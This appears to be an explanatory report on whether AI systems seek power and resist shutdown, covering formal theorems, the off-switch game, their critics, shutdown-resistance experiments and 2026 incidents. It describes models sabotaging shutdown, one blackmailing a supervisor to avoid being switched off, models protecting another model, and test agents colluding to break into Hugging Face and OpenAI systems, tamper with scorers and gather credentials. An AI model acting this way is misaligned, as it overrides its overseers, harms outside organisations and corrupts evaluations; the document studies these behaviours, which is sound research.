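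The proof works by counting. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and the rewards for these three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other four. With 100 rooms instead of two, being off would be best in only one case in 101. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this by reshuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour the larger set as the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

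The theorems rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the agent sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do. "Most" reward functions means most reshufflings of a reward function, all counted equally, including those that anyone would be unlikely to build. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. A related result, about keeping options open, also covers agents that prefer earlier rewards, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

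Seeking power is not always the best policy, even within the model. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only one third, because it is a detour for most goals. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

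*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Its theorem requires only that the decision-maker be retargetable, meaning that a change of settings, such as a different reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. The theorem does not cover a program that picks option A whatever its settings. Requiring only retargetability brings the mathematics closer to real systems, which developers steer by changing rewards. But the result holds for most settings, not all, and developers do not choose settings at random, so the ones they choose may be exceptions.

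### The off-switch game

An agent that is certain of its goal has little to learn from a person who wants to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore studied a robot that aims only to serve a human's preferences but does not know exactly what they are. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

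Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 chance that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting for the human's decision is best for the robot because an informed, rational human lets a good plan through and stops a bad one. The robot can therefore treat the decision as information about its own aim. A bolt of lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would do so whether the plan was good or bad, so the robot would gain nothing by staying exposed to it.

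A robot that is certain its plan is good has no incentive to wait. Acting and waiting are then both worth 10, and even a slight risk that the human will press the switch by mistake makes acting better. Human error also matters when the robot is uncertain. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan stops deferring once the human is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

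Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. The car should not let the child switch it off. A strong AI might similarly decide that no person is competent to switch it off. People may still know better than the AI what they want, but they will often be worse than it at predicting what a complicated plan would do.

The incentive can also fail if the robot has another way to learn what the human wants, because it could then disable the switch, find out and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how too much certainty weakens the incentive to defer, while too much uncertainty makes the robot too inefficient to be useful, so designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness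 gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from.

Later work has changed the rules of the off-switch game but kept its central premise. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send the robot a message and shows that the human has nothing to gain by lying. But the robot's only objective is still to serve human preferences, and most of the reassurance the game offers depends on this. For an agent with any other final goal, a human who can switch it off is an obstacle. The game therefore gives developers a good reason to build agents that are unsure what people want, provided they can get those agents to care about what people want.

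### Resistance without a calculation

Training could also produce resistance more directly, without the AI calculating that resistance would serve its goal or having any idea of its own future. Developers train many agents partly by trial and error, strengthening whatever behaviour came before a completed task. If getting round obstacles often led to success, the agent will become more inclined to get round them, and a command to stop may be one such obstacle.

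Imitation is another possible cause. Language models begin by learning to predict human writing, including scenes where people plead for their lives and stories where computers refuse to be switched off. A model in a similar scene may continue the story. If it has access to real files and accounts, its actions will have real consequences even if it is only imitating a character.

A goal can also generalise badly from training to the real world. Suppose developers train an agent to order a bakery's flour in a simulated shop that never closes. "Order what the owner needs" and "keep ordering" earn the same reward there, so training does not distinguish between them. The difference appears only when a real owner tries to stop ordering. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a critique of those theorems, the philosopher David Thorstad separates what training rewards from what a system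 learns to pursue internally, and notes that some philosophers doubt whether AI systems will learn to pursue any single objective at all.

The cause of an AI's resistance matters because different causes need different remedies. Better rewards and training data might remove resistance that a system learned from bad rewards or from fiction. Resistance that follows from planning would be harder to remove, because it could return with each new long-term goal, and a more capable system would be better at resisting. Models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but the cause cannot be identified from the behaviour alone.

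### Does a machine need a drive to dominate?

LeCun objects that an AI will have no drive to dominate unless people build one in, because humans compete for power as a result of how they evolved, and machines do not share that history. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published a 2019 essay called *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which Turner and colleagues cite among works that attribute the fear of AI dominance to anthropomorphism.

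Bostrom warns against expecting human passions in machines. He says an artificial mind need not care at all about food, status or its own survival, but argues that it could still have reasons to survive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Turner and colleagues make a similar argument with mathematics. The agents in their theorems have no human instincts, and their tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the structure of the environment.

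A defender of LeCun can answer that people write the goals and can make them modest. A robot that fetches one cup of coffee, with strict limits on how it may do so, does not need to conquer anything. Bostrom doubts that a modest goal is enough. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recount them, because each recount slightly raises the chance that it has succeeded. But he adds that this happens only if the agent has nothing better to do and gives up nothing that matters to it by using the resources. If each recount had even a slight downside, the agent would eventually stop.

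LeCun is right that intelligence does not come with a wish to rule, but the agent with the 10-point task disabled its switch without any such wish. His objection does show that much depends on whether developers can set goals and limits reliably. He is optimistic that they can, and the theorems cannot show whether he is right.

### From theorem to prediction

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to a different step. He distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. A superintelligence whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

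Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose. He finds no better than even odds that her choices would promote her survival, intelligence, technology or resources, but he finds that she would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He concludes that this gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

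The bias towards actions that leave more choices later is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, so their results and Gallow's conflict less than they seem to. Gallow warns that having more choices is not the same as surviving or gaining power, though they can coincide. Avoiding shutdown, for example, would usually leave a machine with more choices, because a machine that is off makes none.

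Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are drawn at random, and he thinks it is fair to object that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. Training for helpfulness could reduce the danger, if it works. But companies also train agents to finish long jobs, which could increase the danger, and no customer would pay for an agent that was just as content to be off. An agent trained to finish long jobs is more likely than Sia to lose something by being shut down.

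Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that it need not, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue anything it wants. Gallow finds some support for Bostrom on this question. A reply to the paper on the forum LessWrong argues that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, because people roughly do this and current AIs seem to do it a bit too. If so, AIs might protect their goals whether or not rationality requires it.

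Thorstad's main complaint is that the theorems prove much less than people conclude from them. They show that agents avoid shutdown in a model, but predicting catastrophe requires showing that many kinds of AI would pursue power so hard that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

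Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody designed them. Someone could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the correct moral values among these acts would favour something other than helping, but nobody would conclude that a decent person is likely to hurt her. He finds the same weakness in an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligence strips resources from any region of the universe it does not care about. If its designers made it care most about the region where people live, the model would predict resources flowing towards them.

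His Dreamland example replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If there are 100 rooms outside and 900 states in Dreamland, the best state is in Dreamland for nine out of ten arrangements of the rewards. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would go there and stay. Either this is an easy solution to the whole problem, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

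Dreamland seriously weakens the counting argument. It does much less damage to the example with the 10-point task, which didn't count goals. An agent with an unfinished job would gain nothing from 900 ways of counting sheep. The bank robbery example also has a gap, because Thorstad stays honest thanks to values he already has, and whether an AI would have them is the question in dispute. He points out that existing models can reproduce many human moral judgements, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence would fail to understand that disempowering humanity is wrong. He grants that someone could argue that it would understand this and still not care, but says they would have to defend that claim.

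Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. It is fair to say that this may be hard, but Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show how hard it is.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They note that states also seek power but do not obliterate all their competitors, perhaps because states care at least a little about people elsewhere. But states also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, and a superintelligence might have no rivals to fear.

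### The version that survives

The strongest claim is that almost any sufficiently intelligent AI would, by default, seek enough power to push humanity aside. Nobody has proved this. The existing theorems count goals that nobody would choose to give an AI, and they concern keeping options open rather than taking over the world.

A more modest version of the argument holds up well. An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it plans ahead, if shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and if it could prevent shutdown by giving up less than it would expect to lose from being shut down. It will tend to act on that reason unless it cares more about something else, such as respecting its operators' decisions. The argument doesn't require the agent to be conscious or to want to dominate, and it applies best to agents that work alone on long and valuable tasks, the kind of AI that companies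 are trying hardest to build.

The modest version does not establish how often such agents will resist, because that depends on how well training can make them care about their operators' decisions. It also does not imply that an agent which disables one switch would go on to seize power. Seizing power would usually take far more effort and carry far more risk, out of proportion to most tasks. The danger grows with the size of the goal and with the agent's ability, since a very capable agent may be able to resist with almost no effort or risk.

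## Have AI systems already resisted or escaped control?

AI agents have resisted shutdown in many experiments, and in 2026 agents at several companies broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to touch. No known system has escaped and stayed free. How worrying these cases are depends largely on their cause, and three explanations compete:

- **Finishing a task.** The agent resists because shutdown would leave its work undone.
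- **Misreading instructions.** The agent takes a stop order for a trick, a forgery or part of a puzzle.
- **Seeking independence.** The agent would try to stay on, or to gain power, even with no task to finish and a clear order to stop.

Experimenters can partly distinguish these explanations. If the unfinished task causes the resistance, it should stop when the order comes after the work is done. If misreading is the cause, clearer wording should stop it. Resistance that continued despite both changes would suggest independence.

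### The maths test

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known of these experiments. A model works through maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, it learns that its next request will trigger a shutdown. Palisade published its first results in May 2025, and Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, OpenAI's codex-mini in 30, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

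*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the test to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to. The results varied widely with the model and the wording. Models obeyed the instruction not to interfere less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets before a conversation starts, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers because developers rely on the system prompt to set firm rules.

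*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that resistance to shutdown depended on how the instructions were worded. With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its work. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers wrote that the order took priority over "literally any other instruction".

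### Was it a misunderstanding?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models did not know which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the maths test, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. They ran most versions about 1,000 times.

| What the researchers changed | Trials in which Gemini obeyed at once |
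|---|---|
| Nothing: no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Told it that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told it that shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| Added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Gave no advance word, but sent the order after the task was done | 100% |

The 7 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate obedience as a failure, including an attempt to save work or hand in answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's reasoning also showed signs of confusion. In 89 per cent of the trials in which it was warned in advance and still did not obey at once, the reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

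With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time in about 500 trials each. Even with no resistance in 1,000 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which might matter for a system that runs millions of times a day. But that rate would still fall far short of a robust drive to survive. The threat of being wiped and replaced should have provoked such a drive more than anything else in the test, but it made no measurable difference.

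In Palisade's own follow-up, however, clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its version of the test, it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. The researchers took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to phrasing. They accepted that models could still have a mild preference for self-preservation, but concluded that this test was too noisy to measure it. ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive*, whose headline goes far beyond what the experiments support, reports that Palisade itself lists ambiguous instructions and the last stages of training among the possible causes.

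The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, which accounted for most of the persistent cases, and Palisade's figures for o3 were already close to zero when the user's message was explicit. Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no significant harm and covered only one kind of task. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

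A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would stop them from finishing, as theorists of instrumental goals had predicted, and that clear orders merely outweighed this reasoning. The reader added that developers could not write an explicit order against every harmful shortcut a cleverer system might find. One of the researchers replied that protecting one particular task differs from a general tendency, learned in training, to avoid shutdown whatever the task. He thought the maths test gave no additional evidence of the general tendency.

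There was no resistance when the shutdown order came after the task, which suggests that the agent was trying to finish the task rather than gain independence. But an agent that sabotages its own shutdown to finish a maths quiz has still resisted control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by ARY News, accepts that the scenarios are contrived but thinks they show where safety training falls short. He expects a survival drive "by default unless we try very hard to avoid it".

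### The robot dog

In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* described an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog. The researchers let the model see through the dog's camera and asked it to patrol. Pressing a red button in the room, labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would switch the robot off at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulation but did not eliminate it.

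Ten trials are enough to show that the behaviour can occur on a real machine, but too few to estimate precisely how often it does. With 3 cases in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The difference between the dog and the simulation may also be due to chance. If the true rate on the physical dog were 52 per cent, ten trials would still produce three or fewer cases about one time in seven.

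The patrol was an unfinished task, so this test, like the maths problems, cannot distinguish between a model trying to finish its task and one seeking independence. The robot's body also added little to the model's ability to resist. In the example Palisade Research gives, the resistance took place in software, and a model without a robot body could have done the same. The experiment mainly shows that a robot's stop button is only as reliable as the software behind it.

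### Blackmail and loyalty

Two other experiments are harder to explain by unclear orders. In one, which Thorstad describes, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model had not misread an order to stop, since it learned of the plan from other people's emails. But the emails combined a threat, a secret and a deadline, as thrillers often do, so the model may have been continuing a familiar story.

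In the other experiment, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models a task whose completion would shut down another AI model. According to Fortune (2026), all seven acted to protect the other model, in some cases by deceiving people or disabling its shutdown. They might have been imitating human loyalty or following a learned reluctance to destroy things. A drive to finish the task cannot explain their behavior, because finishing it would have shut the other model down. A drive for independence doesn't obviously explain it either, since the models were not defending themselves. Whatever the cause, the result matters for any plan that relies on one AI to supervise another and switch it off.

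### Power-seeking in ordinary work

Tests designed to provoke resistance are weak evidence of how often models resist in ordinary use. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, July 2026) therefore studied models doing routine work. It put seven models in charge of a sealed-off Linux computer and gave each one ten maintenance and security tasks in a row. Each task had a harmless solution, but taking extra access or resources would have looked useful. The researchers looked for anything beyond what the job required, such as extra privileges, hidden activity or preparations to avoid being shut down.

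The researchers ran four versions of the experiment. One included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests, one included a notice that people would review its work for shortcuts, one included both and one included neither. Each model did the ten tasks ten times in every version, for a total of 2,800 runs. An AI judge flagged 51 runs as power-seeking, and human reviewers upheld 40 of these, or 1.4 per cent of all runs. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6 per cent. To test the judge, the researchers also explicitly told one model to seek power, and the judge flagged it every time.

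The termination warning is the best test of independence in the study, and it did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 1 per cent of tasks (about 7) when the model had only that warning, and 2 per cent (about 14) when it had neither message. These are too few cases to conclude that the threat made models behave better, but a strong survival drive should have raised the number of flagged tasks. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, did react to the threat. It kept checking its score against the 70 per cent line and went back to repair earlier tasks, announcing that it was doing so.

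Models sought power more often when tasks took them longer. Those that needed 16 to 20 turns did so in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for those that finished within five. Models may seek more power when an ordinary approach fails, but they could also just be confused, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate. Azarm and colleagues judged some of its flagged actions to be errors, such as starting the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it.

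The low headline figures for power-seeking exclude the disobedience that matters most here, which Azarm and colleagues scored separately. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts. The models mostly argued that the alert was forged. Opus reasoned that a genuine alert would have come as a system message, which the researchers had no way to send mid-conversation. The suspicion was mistaken, but companies do train models to distrust strangers who claim authority.

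### When the model can check the order

A later experiment removed much of that excuse. In *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and gave the model a tool for checking whether the request carried its operator's digital signature. They ran 63,000 trials across seven models and six kinds of request, including a plain order, a production emergency and a warning about costs.

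The models failed to stop in about 2 per cent of trials. The rate was 0.8 per cent on one standard set of programming problems, 3.6 per cent on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, and 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded from real developers' work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three.

The team also ran the test without the signature tool, and hid fake stop requests in files that the model had to read. Stopping in response to a fake request is a mistake. The figures below are for Terminal-Bench.

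| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

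Fable 5's rate of resisting requests to stop fell from 23 per cent to zero once it could check who was asking. Much of the apparent resistance in simpler tests may therefore be caution about forged orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stops when asked, but it would also stop for a saboteur.

Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure to stop. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These amount to less than 1 per cent of all trials in that setting, and some were clerical errors. In 18.5 per cent of the failures there, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In other cases, the model was explicitly trying to finish the task. When asked to stop because the budget was nearly gone, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

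| Stated reason for not stopping | Programming problems | Terminal-Bench | Developers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looked suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task came first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work was nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Self-preservation and freedom are not among the main stated reasons, but stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, and half the failures on the programming problems came with no reason. Biyani and colleagues also note that every goal in their test came from a user. A model that had acquired its own goal in training might resist more. The test would also give a perfect score to an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request.

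Models might also behave better because they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can hide dangerous behaviour. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models rate how much each transcript looked like an evaluation. The developers' sessions scored 0.79 on average, about the same as transcripts from real use, which scored 0.81. The standard problems scored above 0.94. The low rate of resistance in the developers' sessions is therefore harder to attribute to models recognising a test, although a model under test may notice clues that the judges missed.

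### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated computers and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software, without many of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was behind most of the activity.

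The agents were supposed to work alone. They found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, and from about 10 July they moved into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran programs on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Other agents later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI itself. An alert on 19 July led to the investigation that uncovered all this. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance.

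OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had been trying to do. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment from the company, according to an extract reprinted by the blog beSpacific (2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the exercises, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

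Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers to the exercises. But they had read that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating, so they kept going to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, and the effort did not improve their scores.

Impossible exercises seem to have been a large part of the cause. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating had been growing during the research model's training, which had reinforced it. An agent will look for another route if it has learned to get round obstacles, faces an exercise it cannot solve and has no accepted way to give up.

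The agents' misreading of their limits also contributed, though one noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky. Another hesitated but went ahead after a third posted "GO" on the board, treating a peer's message as permission. Some refused to take part. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online guide to the investigators' data, counts at least twenty agents that questioned whether to join in the attack or other cheating, and three that considered warning people, though none did.

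There is less evidence that AI systems have sought independence, but there is some. OpenAI says that some agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to what theorists call instrumental power-seeking, and it happened without anyone designing a test for it. But agents also persuaded others to end their own runs deliberately so that the group could learn how the scorer reacted. Agents driven to survive would be unlikely to agree to that. The behavior fits better with Bostrom's suggestion that an agent with many copies may care more about its goal than about any one copy.

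Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried hard to deceive the scorer. His team looked almost only at activity between 7 and 13 July. The team's remit did not include the agents' later break-in at OpenAI, in which they gained control of the computers of the people who were supposed to be controlling them, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

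Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The same model almost always stopped when Biyani and colleagues asked it to, but nobody had told the agents at Hugging Face to stop. A model's obedience to stop orders offers no protection while the people who could give them do not know what is happening. Safeguards still made a large difference. The tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service.

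For more than a week, hundreds of agents acted on outside systems with nobody directing them. By the usual definitions this was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI could end the evaluations once it understood them, and it then locked away the research model's weights. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

### Other incidents of 2026

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Veiga identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. That makes the cases a poor guide to how the public products behave, but AI companies run their newest and least tested models in their own laboratories.

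The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described agents escaping their isolated test environments to cheat on tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Discussing that report on a podcast, Robert Wiblin describes a mild incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model for part of a job, but the account it was given had run out of credit. It noticed that the scorer checked only the results, and used a free model from elsewhere on the internet. Wiblin thinks shortages like this are the main reason agents of mid-2026 might run copies or programs without permission, because extra computing power helps them finish their tasks.

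The best explanation for most of these incidents is that the agents were trying to finish a task, often while misjudging what their operators would accept. Outsiders can't work out how common such incidents are, because the companies have published cases but not how many agents they ran or how many runs they checked. A count of known cases also leaves out those that monitors missed, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents' message board meant. METR wants companies to log every such incident and let outside investigators examine what drove the agents in the most serious ones and how their training produced it.

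## Which limits of the human body would an AI not share?

The third step in the argument for fearing an escaped AI is that software has none of the limits of a human intruder, who sits in one place, types with one pair of hands, needs sleep and can go to prison. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and stopping any one of them would hardly have slowed the attack.

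Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes ten advantages of digital minds, and AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala's 2012 paper *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* had already given a similar list, which also covers uploads, hypothetical copies of human minds that run on computers. Both lists are older than today's language models. Now that there are real systems to measure, some of the advantages look much smaller than they did in theory.

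### One place and one pair of hands

A person can be in only one place at a time, but the same model can run in Virginia and Singapore at once, so wiping the machines in Virginia doesn't affect the instances in Singapore.

A model needs time to move to another computer because its files are large. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at one bit per parameter, the file would exceed a terabyte and take nearly three hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a more realistic eight bits, sending it would take about 22 hours, which would give a watchful security team a chance to notice.

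The copy also needs somewhere to run. Sotala estimated that one digital mind could make about 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked personal computers, with each copy spread across many computers. He assumed that the mind would hack no better than the best criminals of 2012 and that personal computers would become a hundred times more powerful. Today's leading models are too large for a personal computer and need groups of specialised chips with a lot of fast memory, most of which are in data centres. Smaller models run on home computers but are less capable. An escaping model therefore has far fewer places to run than there are computers on the internet.

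Many instances can work at the same time, which gives an AI something like extra pairs of hands. Suppose a thousand instances work for a week without a break:

1,000 × 168 hours = 168,000 hours

A thousand copies of an AI working nonstop for a week would put in 168,000 hours, which would take one person 84 years at 2,000 hours a year. No lone criminal could do that much work. A company with a thousand employees would put in the same hours in just over four weeks, so the AI's advantage over a large organisation is much smaller. The copies also couldn't do in a week everything that one person could do in 84 years, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

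The AI's extra copies can also only do digital work. The research group Epoch AI points out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that software can be copied almost instantly, but factories have to build each robot from real parts.

### Slow nerves

Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with microprocessors, which run at about 2 billion cycles a second, 10 million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while computers can send signals to each other at the speed of light. If any two parts of a system had to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain could be at most about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be 1,500 kilometres across.

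*How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions or billions of times. Existing systems are far slower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that leading agents produce about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. That is roughly 75 words a second, or 30 times as fast as people talk. But people may think faster than they talk. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times the speed of human thought, and by that standard today's agents think only seven or eight times as fast as people.

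Most of the 10-million-fold speed advantage over neurons disappears because a model has to do an enormous number of calculations for every word. Neurons are slow, but billions of them work at once.

Forecasters expect AI's speed advantage over people to grow. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a future model that takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that it might be limited by how quickly the physical world or other software responds. AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

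Distance also slows an AI down. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal to the far side of the world and back takes a fifth of a second, about as long as a person takes to press a button when a lamp comes on. An AI that controlled a machine on the far side of the world would react no faster than a person standing beside the machine.

Even today's speeds make supervision hard. An agent that writes 75 words a second produces 270,000 words in an hour, and a person would need 18 hours to read them at 250 words a minute. Sandberg (2018) calls such differences in speed between computation and control "cybernetic gaps", and thinks they seriously threaten people's ability to control technology. Wiener made a similar argument in 1960. Supervisors can use other AI systems to do the reading, but then they have to trust those systems.

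### Fatigue

Bostrom writes that brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay permanently after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. Sotala writes that even an uploaded human mind could avoid tiredness if someone saved a copy of it while it was rested and swapped that copy in whenever the working one got tired. Language models already work rather like this. Every session starts from the same weights, so a 12-hour job doesn't leave the model tired for the next one.

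Something like fatigue can still appear within a session. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and on a long job it may lose track of an early instruction among the later text. A new instance can take over from the old one's notes, but it will miss whatever they leave out, as people do when shifts change. This may help explain why even the best public models still fail about half of METR's 27-hour tasks.

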